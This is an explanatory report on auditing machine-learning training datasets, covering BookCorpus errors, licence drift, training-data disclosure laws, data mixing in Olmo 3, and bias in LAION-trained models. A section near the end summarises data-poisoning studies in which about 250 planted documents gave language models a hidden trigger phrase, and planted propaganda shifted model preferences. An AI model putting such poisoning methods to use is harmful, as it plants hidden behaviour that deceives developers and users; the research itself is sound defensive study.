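| 16 genres | 16 genre folders, with 26.1% of the files in romance |

The count of books is wrong for a simple reason. Of the 7,185 books, 4,255 occur once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, 82 four times and six five times:

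4,255 + 2 × 2,101 + 3 × 741 + 4 × 82 + 5 × 6 = 11,038

Smashwords lists some books under several genres, and the curators saved a copy in each genre's folder. They evidently reported the number of files as the number of books, though about 35% of the files are repeats. Bandy and Vincent note that these repeats did not necessarily harm the original project, but repeated text is a known problem in training language models.

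The curators may have followed their stated procedure despite the short files. Smashwords lets visitors filter for books of over 20,000 words, and the curators probably used that setting instead of counting words themselves. The files for individual books also contain 173 million fewer words than the two large files of sentences, possibly because some book files were damaged or emptied after the curators extracted the sentences.

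The copyright notices are more serious. Bandy and Vincent found 220 copies of two sentences that forbid redistributing the book, one of which begins "although this is a free book". They also found 788 notices telling readers who did not buy the book to buy their own copy. They searched only for exact wordings, so there may be many more notices. Because some files are repeated, the number of books containing these notices is smaller than the number of notices. The curators did not claim to have the authors' permission and stated no licence for the dataset, so anyone who took "free" to mean free of restrictions was making an assumption.

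Bandy and Vincent also count the dataset's high share of romance as a deficiency, since romances made up only 16.0% of all books listed on Smashwords in April 2021. But the curators had disclosed that romance was a large category, with 2,865 books, and had not promised a representative selection. The 16.0% figure also covers the site's whole stock several years later, including paid books.

Almost a million sentences, or 1.3% of the total, contain a word from a widely used list of obscenities. Some are harmless ("oh, shit." occurs 250 times) and others are pornographic or include slurs. The curators do not mention offensive language in their description.

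### Missing, false and undefined statements

The documentation for BookCorpus misstated the number of books and omitted the licence. An auditor can find an omission by reading the documentation, but has to examine the data to find a false statement. Surveys of documentation therefore mostly measure omissions.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected the documentation of all 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. The site provides a template called a dataset card, which resembles a datasheet. They found that 71.5% of the datasets had no card or an empty one. They then read a random sample of 321 of the remaining cards, and found that curators had filled in some sections much more often than others:

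| Part of the card | Share with content |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 68% |
| Structure of the dataset | 67% |
| Licence | 41% |
| Who curated the dataset | 21% |
| How the curators created it | 17% |
| Considerations for use, such as biases | 9% |

Only about 12% of the datasets therefore had a card with the licence section filled in (28.5% × 41%). The cards of popular datasets were not significantly more complete than those of unpopular ones. Some curators may have documented their datasets elsewhere, such as in a paper or on GitHub. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues checked whether each section contained the right kind of information, but not whether it was true.

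Problem reports provide some evidence of false statements in documentation. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI agents that look for faults in datasets, uses 221 cases drawn from problems that people had reported on eight dataset platforms. Of the 83 cases with faulty documentation, 52 involved insufficient information and 27 involved wrong information. One dataset's description gave the number of stories as 194, but the file had 190.

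The researchers chose the cases, so these numbers don't show how common either fault is. They probably understate the share of false statements, because users readily notice a blank section but rarely recount the data. Software can do some of that recounting, as with the impossible language scores in FineWeb2.

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their origins, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, they found that over 70% of licences were missing and reported error rates of over 50%. A cautious developer may investigate a missing licence, but has less reason to check when a dataset is wrongly listed as licensed for commercial use.

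More recently, Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 3,338 datasets and found that 96.5% lacked the licence text that their permissive labels require. Only 2.3% had both the text and the required copyright notice. This too is mostly a finding about missing documents. The owner of a dataset labelled "MIT" may have meant to allow reuse even if the licence text is missing.

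A statement can also be too vague to be true or false. In *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), Zhao and colleagues examined 135 image and text datasets and found that curators often use terms such as "diversity" without defining or testing them. They recommend a practice from the social sciences, in which a researcher defines a concept, chooses something measurable to represent it, and then checks that the measurement captures the concept as defined.

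BookCorpus shows why the definition matters, although its curators did not call it diverse. Its 16 genres are very unequal in size. If *pᵢ* is the share of files in genre *i*, the chance that two randomly chosen files belong to the same genre is the sum of all the *pᵢ*², or 0.118. The inverse of this sum, a common measure of diversity, is about 8.5, so BookCorpus is about as diverse as a collection spread evenly over eight or nine genres. A curator could defend either 16 or 8.5, but an auditor can test a claim of diversity only if the curator says which measure it uses.

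### How errors spread when people copy datasets

Copies of a dataset usually keep its faults but may lack its documentation or any later corrections. Bandy and Vincent found no published list of corrections for BookCorpus. The curators had stopped distributing it and told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser did so, and EleutherAI included the result in The Pile as BookCorpus2. This version has 17,868 text files and also contains duplicates. It circulates under other names too, such as BookCorpusNew and Books1, so a developer who reports training on "BookCorpus" may mean any of several collections.

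Licence labels change as well. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the licence labels in 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it and a GitHub program that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A few popular datasets caused most of these gaps. BookCorpus, which still has no declared licence, reaches 1,695 applications through the models trained on it.

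Even where every step had a licence, 37.5% of the chains lost at least one type of condition. "Sharealike" licences, which require people who adapt a work to release the result under the same terms, were kept through to the application in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%), compared with 95.1% for permissive licences.

The 62.3% figure is a share of chains rather than applications, and each of the 24,076 applications appears in almost ten chains on average. The team also counted labels such as "other" as undeclared, although some of these datasets may have their own terms. The high survival rate of permissive licences may partly reflect habit, since a programmer who always chooses the MIT licence will match a permissive dataset by coincidence. It is also debatable whether a model has to carry the licence of its training data. The audit therefore shows that labels do not preserve information about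 earlier conditions, but it does not show how many developers broke the law. It also covers only models whose makers declare their training data on Hugging Face, about 7% of the models on the site.

A false license label can be costly. The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik but circulated under an MIT license label. Several companies trained models on it before a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues link Books3 to the lawsuit over pirated books that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Before the settlement, the judge had held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

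Withdrawing a dataset does little to stop people using it. In 2021 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of photographs of people. Curators had withdrawn two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019, but researchers continued to use copies and derived datasets, as they did with Tiny Images. A derived dataset often has a new name and host, so its users may never learn that the original curators withdrew the pictures. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan argue that curators, publishers and users should share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life, because curators alone cannot control it after release.

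### What a mismatch says about the curator's intent

When the data does not match the documentation, the curator may have held the stated aim but carried it out badly, worded it so loosely that readers expected more than the curator had committed to, or never held it. The faulty items rarely show which of these happened, because a slur in a supposedly clean dataset looks the same whether the filter missed it or nobody intended to remove it.

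What a curator knew before the audit is usually the best evidence of whether they misled people. Dolma's curators openly chose a weak toxicity filter, so the toxic text left in the dataset shows that they cared more about size, not that they misled anyone. If they had hidden their tests and advertised the dataset as clean, the same text would be evidence of deception. It also matters how easily the curator could have found the fault, since missing a few thousand illegal images among billions is easier to excuse than failing to read a list of labels.

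A curator's reply to an audit is weaker evidence, because nearly anyone facing bad publicity will apologise and restate good intentions. A reply is more informative if the curator admits something specific that they could have denied, as LAION did when it conceded that illegal links had passed its filters. The curators of Tiny Images did not object to prejudicial images until their withdrawal letter. They may have held that view all along and never thought about the labels, which would be negligence but not bad faith.

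A repair is better evidence of curators' intentions when it takes effort and addresses the cause of the problem. LAION's work on Re-LAION-5B is consistent with a sincere aim that the original filter was too weak to achieve. Removing a download link takes a few minutes and is compatible with any intention. When the BookCorpus link was removed, the files stayed on the server, where Bandy and Vincent found them.

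BookCorpus's wrong count of 11,038 was most likely an accident, since anyone with the files can reproduce it by adding up the genre folders, and the curators had little reason to exaggerate. Their attitude to copyright is harder to judge. The copyright notices were in the text they had collected, and *The Guardian* reported authors' objections in 2016, so they probably knew of the problem from then on. But they never stated an aim of respecting the authors' terms, so nobody can say they abandoned one.

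The direction of the errors can also help show whether they were accidental. Random mistakes should sometimes make a licence stricter than the original. In the chains that Jewitt and colleagues studied, 93.1% of changes from datasets with copyleft licences led to models with permissive ones. Random typing errors are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, but it does not prove dishonesty, since developers may have chosen their usual licence without checking the data. People who re-upload a dataset may also know less than its original curator. Someone who later copied Books3 with its MIT label might have believed the label, though anyone who knew the books came from a pirate library had no good reason to.

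### Summaries that the law requires

Until recently, companies that trained models on secret data could choose whether to describe that data. The European Union and California now require them to publish a summary.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to summarise their training data using a six-page template that the European Commission's AI Office issued on 24 July 2025. Providers must give the sources of their public, private, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic data, and describe what they did to remove illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce it during the first year. The powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 cover these summaries, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI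 Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as an official summary. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. "Transparency" measures how clear and complete the information is, and "usefulness" measures how easily people can find, understand and act on it.

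| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections of the template. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

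Blankvoort and colleagues distinguish "good faith" summaries, in which the provider has conscientiously tried to fill in every field, from "bad faith" ones with gaps and unclear answers. The distinction is useful for grading documents but is weak evidence of intent, because a provider may leave gaps out of haste or fill in every field with false statements. The evaluators graded the summaries without comparing them with the training data. Bria's high score partly reflects the template, which requires relatively little information about licensed data. Outsiders can search much of the web text behind Apertus, but not Bria's private collection.

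California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It lists 12 disclosure topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. The law does not require a searchable list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users.

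California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary". The law firm ECJ notes that legislators chose this phrase to replace a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, it is unclear whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The law sets no penalties of its own, though the state could probably enforce it under its unfair competition law.

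xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech and would expose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The judge wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, as MLex (2026) reported. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also undermine other disclosure rules.

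### Checking a summary of secret data

Undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and illegal material, as a group of AI researchers supporting California told the appeals court, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A short summary can conceal them too. For example, Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that a survivor of child abuse, suing as Jane Doe, alleges in a lawsuit filed on 26 August 2026 that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse. The complaint also alleges that the company's terms allow it to train on public posts on X and on Grok's own output by default.

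These are allegations, and xAI's summary is too general to confirm or refute them. It lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material, and that description would be accurate whether or not the images were included. To test the allegations, an organisation authorised to handle such images would need access to the training files or their hashes. A court could order this access in the lawsuit.

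Regulators can also ask questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful, because an employee who has seen the data can recognise a false summary that looks complete to everyone else. A company's written answers are still its own account, unless the regulator also asks for records to compare with the data.

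A technical method could let outsiders test some claims without seeing the data. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, propose that developers publish a Bloom filter, a compact record of hashes:

1. The developer cuts every document into consecutive pieces of 50 characters.
2. A program hashes each piece and uses the result to switch on certain positions in a long row of bits, which all start at zero.
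3. The developer publishes the row of bits and keeps the text secret.
4. An outsider who wants to look up a passage takes every run of 50 characters in it, hashes each one in the same way, and checks whether the matching positions are on.

The 50-character pieces do not overlap, so a copied passage is certain to contain a whole piece only if it is at least 99 characters long. The filter never misses a piece that is in the data, but with the settings used, it gives a false match for about one in 1,000 runs that are not. A passage of 1,000 characters contains 951 runs of 50 characters, so it produces about one false match on average. Genuine copying produces a series of matches exactly 50 characters apart. If false matches are independent, the chance of three in a row at that spacing somewhere in the passage is below one in a million.

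The filter for The Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the dataset's size. An author could use it to check whether the dataset contains a novel, and an auditor could use it to look for a known hateful text. It would not help test a general claim, such as that the developer removed hate speech, because the user has to supply the exact wording. Changing one letter in every 50 characters would also hide a copy. Someone could misuse the filter to test guesses about private text, although the length of the pieces it matches makes this harder.

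The greatest weakness is that a dishonest developer could leave some files out before building the filter. For a public dataset like The Pile, anyone can rebuild the filter and compare it with the developer's version. For secret data, a regulator or another trusted party would have to do this inside the company, using the files that actually went into training.

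## From the documented dataset to the trained model

A datasheet can be completely accurate and still mislead readers about what a model was trained on, because it describes the dataset as the curator released it. Developers seldom train on exactly that dataset. They download what is still online, discard part of it and train on some of the rest several times. As a result, a source that makes up a tenth of the dataset may supply half of the training data or none of it.

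### Weights and repeated passes

Suppose one source makes up 10% of a corpus, and the model sees it ten times but everything else only once. The source's share of training is then

(0.10 × 10) / (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 53%

Repeating a source during training also changes the prevalence of unwanted material. If 0.1% of the pages in the repeated source break a rule and 0.01% of all other pages do, the prevalence is 0.019% in the corpus but 0.057% in the training text, counting repeats. Even a perfect sample of the corpus would understate the prevalence in training by a factor of three.

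The Allen Institute for AI has published the figures this calculation needs for Olmo 3, its family of language models from late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists both the cleaned text they collected (the pool) and the text they used in the main stage of training (the mix).

| Source | Pool, tokens | Mix, tokens | Mix divided by pool | Share of pool | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
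| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 0.37% | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | 0.23% | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

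The share of maths pages is seven times as large in the mix as in the pool. The differences are even greater within the ordinary web pages. The team sorted these pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and set a repetition rate for each of the 480 groups. In the example they show, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times, the maximum they allowed.

The researchers chose the proportion of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixes, fitting a formula that predicts test results from the mix, and picking the mix with the best prediction. The tests cover subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge. This procedure could unintentionally raise or lower the share of a topic that contains a lot of abusive or private text.

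The pool has 9.67 billion web documents and the mix has 3.15 billion, so at least two thirds of the web documents in the pool were never used to train Olmo 3. The true share may be higher, because the count for the mix may include repeats. Finding an abusive page in the pool is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from it. The institute released both the pool and the mix, so auditors can check whether the page is in the mix, although the released mix is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled.

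A source's share of the training tokens is only a rough guide to its influence on the model. After the main stage, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens. About two thirds of these were maths, code, questions and answers, instructions and worked reasoning, much of it generated by other models. This later stage made up under 2% of all the tokens, but Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of the main stage partly because it has an outsized effect on test results.

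### Duplicates and dead links

Duplicates give some texts more weight in training than others, without anyone having chosen those weights. After basic filtering, Olmo 3's web collection had 38.7 billion documents, but only 12.8 billion were distinct, so each text occurred three times on average. A page that 100 sites had reposted would have counted 33 times as much as the average text. The team removed the copies, which gave each distinct text the same weight. They also removed near-copies and repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

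An audit of the raw crawl can therefore overstate or understate the share of abusive pages that remain after deduplication. If most of these pages are copied spam, their share falls. If they are original rants that each appeared once, their share roughly triples because the rest of the dataset has shrunk.

Image datasets have the same problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en, or about 700 million, are duplicates. It also cites evidence that image generators can reproduce training images exactly when those images occur many times. Curators usually publish only the size of a dataset, but the number of copies may matter more to someone whose photograph is in it.

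Link rot changes a dataset after its release. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy downloaded in September 2022, about a year after the release. It had 375.7 million pairs, 90.7% of the original. About 30% of the LAION-5B addresses that Thiel checked in 2023 were dead, and 21.4% of the CommonPool downloads failed in April 2025, two years after that dataset's release. These figures come from three different collections, so they don't describe a single rate of decay, but they mean that two developers who follow the same datasheet a few years apart will train on different images.

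Thiel expected links to abuse images to stop working sooner than other links, and the same is probably true of links to private images. A late audit will therefore tend to find less of this material than an early developer downloaded, and the developer may still have images that nobody else can inspect.

### What is known about Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel's audit raised, but could not settle, the question of whether Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator from 2022, was trained on images of child abuse. Its developers trained it first on the English part of LAION-5B, then on subsets selected for resolution and predicted visual appeal.

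The English part has 2.32 billion of the 5.85 billion pairs, or 40%. If the 1,008 links that outside organisations confirmed were spread evenly across languages, the English part would contain about 400 of them. Those links still worked in late 2023, so they presumably worked in 2022 as well. The developers therefore very likely downloaded some of these images and trained the model on at least a few. Stanford stated as fact in its headline that image generators had trained on child abuse. This is strictly an inference from the dataset's contents, though a reasonable one.

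The number of images used in training is much less certain. The links may not have been spread evenly, and a training run might not use every pair. The audit also does not show how many of the images were in the later subsets, where repeated passes would have given them more weight.

The audit also does not show how much these images contributed to the model's ability to produce abuse imagery. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, and LAION-5B contained a great deal of adult pornography as well as ordinary photographs of children, so a model trained without the illegal images might have the same ability. Testing this would require training a second model in the same way on the same data minus the illegal images. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also public, so users can train it further on their own images, and the output of a modified copy is little evidence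 of what the original data contributed.

### Models trained on two LAION datasets

Birhane and her colleagues tried to measure a dataset's effect on models more directly. The OpenCLIP project publishes models built like CLIP, and for some designs it offers one version trained on LAION-400M and another on LAION-2B-en. The researchers tested these versions with 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database. The photographs show paid volunteers who stated their own race and gender, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt.

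For each photograph, the model had to pick the best of eight captions of the form "a photo of a …". One was "human being", four named animals, and the other three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but "human being" came from a test OpenAI had run on the original CLIP.

In their 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues reported results for the largest design, which has 428 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The version trained on LAION-400M labelled 18.6% of the faces "human being", compared with 9.4% for the version trained on LAION-2B-en. Between the two versions, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%.

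A follow-up study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), evaluated 14 models, including two smaller designs, and its results complicate the earlier findings. The table gives the share of faces labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M and then by those trained on LAION-2B-en. Some figures average several versions of a model, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

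| Design | Parameters | Black men | Latino men | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 44% → 33% |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 81% → 8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 21% → 41% |

With the larger dataset, the large model used the label far more often and both small models used it less. The dataset changed in the same way for all three models, so the change in content can't explain the pattern by itself. The first paper's conclusion that a larger dataset made the bias worse holds only for the large model.

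Even there, much of the change was from one insulting label to another. For Black men, the large model's use of "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points in one of the paper's comparisons, while its use of "suspicious person" fell by 65. The low scores for "human being" are also hard to interpret, because people rarely caption portraits online as "a photo of a human being". The 2024 paper acknowledges that replacing this caption with a synonym could reverse the results. These problems don't excuse a model that labels three quarters of Black men as criminals, but they make it hard to trace the cause with this test.

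The two datasets differ in several ways at once:

- LAION-2B-en is more than five times as large.
- Its curators accepted looser matches between image and caption, and its captions have a slightly higher rate of flagged hate speech.
- The training also differed. The large model went through LAION-400M 32 times, which comes to about 13 billion image views. The name of its counterpart indicates 32 billion views, or about 14 passes over LAION-2B-en. It therefore trained more than twice as long but saw each picture less than half as often.

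Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size, the number of passes through the data and other settings outside their control probably influenced the results. Dataset size alone may also have an effect. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the snap judgements of character that people make from faces. They found that the size of a model's training dataset predicted how closely the structure of its judgements resembled the structure of human judgements.

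To separate the effect of a dataset's content from that of its size, a researcher could draw 400 million random pairs from LAION-2B-en and train a model on them for the same number of views as its LAION-400M counterpart. Any difference between the two models would come from content, while any difference between the first model and one trained on all of LAION-2B-en for the same number of views would come from size. Training on two copies of the data, one with the hateful captions removed, would show how much those captions contribute. Birhane and colleagues could not do this because they tested models that others had already trained.

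There is better evidence that the ordinary contents of a dataset shape a model. Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, and counted how often men and women appeared with particular words. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset. They also found that men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related text more often than expected. A model could therefore learn to associate Black faces with crime from accurately captioned news photographs, which a hate speech filter would not remove.

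### Very few documents can be enough

In a controlled experiment, researchers train models that differ only in their data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

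Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, but not from 100, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical for large models. In these experiments, the result depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

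The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one document in 620,000 was planted. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to check nearly 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

This result does not show that 250 hateful pages would make a model hateful. The planted documents all taught the same response to the same phrase, and nothing else in the data contradicted it. The hateful pages that a filter misses differ from one another, and they compete with millions of non-hateful pages about the same people. The effect may also fade, since a similar planted behaviour slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues trained the model on more clean text.

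*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) is closer to the case of leftover propaganda. It describes text planted in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred that entity 55.3% of the time without any planted text, 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The share of planted text did matter here, and there was no sharp threshold.

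Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, removed much of this shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it at the highest rate, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Even these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

### Filtering out knowledge

Filtering can also have a large effect on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models on harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

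The filtered models did no better than chance when each possible answer was scored separately, so that they could not compare the options. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not restore the missing knowledge to the level of the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models could still use such information when it was in their context, so filtering does not protect against a model that can search the web.

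C4's blocklist removed a similar share of pages but left much toxic text behind, probably because hateful writing, unlike virology, needs no technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents. They suggest it works less well for a tendency such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere because it doesn't depend on particular facts.

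They also note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels behind their filter and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were nearly perfect, but further errors made less difference once the labels were poor. Raising a filter's recall (the share of targeted items it catches) from 98% to 99% may therefore matter more than the size of the improvement suggests.

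*DETER* (November 2026) reports on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters and uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. But the largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. Also training the model against medical text raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens, which is still small by the paper's account.

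This looks much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts needed to answer a question. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. Even so, *Deep Ignorance* may overstate how long filtered knowledge stays lost.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

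The results for toxic language are less favourable to strict filtering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

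The table compares models trained on data containing 0% and 10% 4chan text on two tests designed to provoke toxic replies, scored from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The last column shows the error in predicting ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
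| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 4chan text | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 4chan text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan text, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic before steering but made the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on a lot of abuse represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it without disturbing as much else. They found some support for this when they looked for internal representations of toxicity in models trained with and without the 4chan text.

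The advantage is clearest on the first test, where the 4chan model with weak steering beat the C4 model with strong steering, and its predictions worsened less. The advantage is smaller on the second test, where the two were practically tied. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at an error of 2.85 with medium steering, and the C4 model scored 13.3 at 2.88 with strong steering. The advantage also depends on the treatment. The 4chan model's Toxigen score was only 1.7 points lower than the C4 model's after one common kind of fine-tuning, but 11.4 points lower after another.

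The experiment is a poor defence of a filter that lets toxic text through. The smallest amount of 4chan text added was 5%, far more than the toxic share that most audits have found. Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, but audits of C4 contradict this, so even their cleanest model was trained on some. A developer who releases a model without later treatment gets only the increase in toxicity.

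*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed the most toxic documents from The Pile and trained a model on the rest.

| Share of The Pile removed | Change in toxic output | Change in ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| 2.6% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| 9.2% | −18.1% | −1.0% |

Toxic output and the ability to recognise toxicity both declined, but toxic output fell much more. Removing the most toxic 1% of the training data achieved little, probably because the remaining 99% contained plenty of milder examples.

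Low-quality text in general seems to do little harm to a model's average performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model reached its best result on the unfiltered Common Crawl pool, and describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient". This result concerns how well a model predicts text on average, and a model could do well on that measure and still have learned a planted phrase or someone's address.

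### When a small leftover share can matter

A small share of documents that filtering missed can matter when a few are enough to teach the model something and the rest of the data does not contradict them. This is true of a planted phrase, probably true of a rare technical method, and can be true of a private detail, such as a home address, if it recurs often enough. A model has one chance to memorise a resume that appears on one page in a source it sees once. If the source contains ten copies of that page from different sites and the developer repeats the source seven times, the model sees the resume 70 times. The prevalence reported in a datasheet or an audit would not reveal this difference unless someone also published the number of copies and passes.

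A small share of unwanted documents probably matters little when the concern is a general tendency, such as rudeness or prejudice, and the documents are varied and not repeated. The audit of Dolma estimated that about 0.05% of its documents were extremist or hateful. Removing toxic text that made up 18 times that share of The Pile lowered toxic output by only 2%, so removing Dolma's remaining extremist documents would probably not measurably change a model's general behaviour. Later fine-tuning would probably have a larger effect. The documents could still matter if they were concentrated in a source that the developer repeated, or if many of them contained the same unusual claim.

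Some material in a dataset is a problem whether or not it affects the trained model. A developer who downloads an image of child abuse has copied it, even if the image has no effect on the model's behavior, and someone's passport in a public training set is exposed to everyone who downloads the set.
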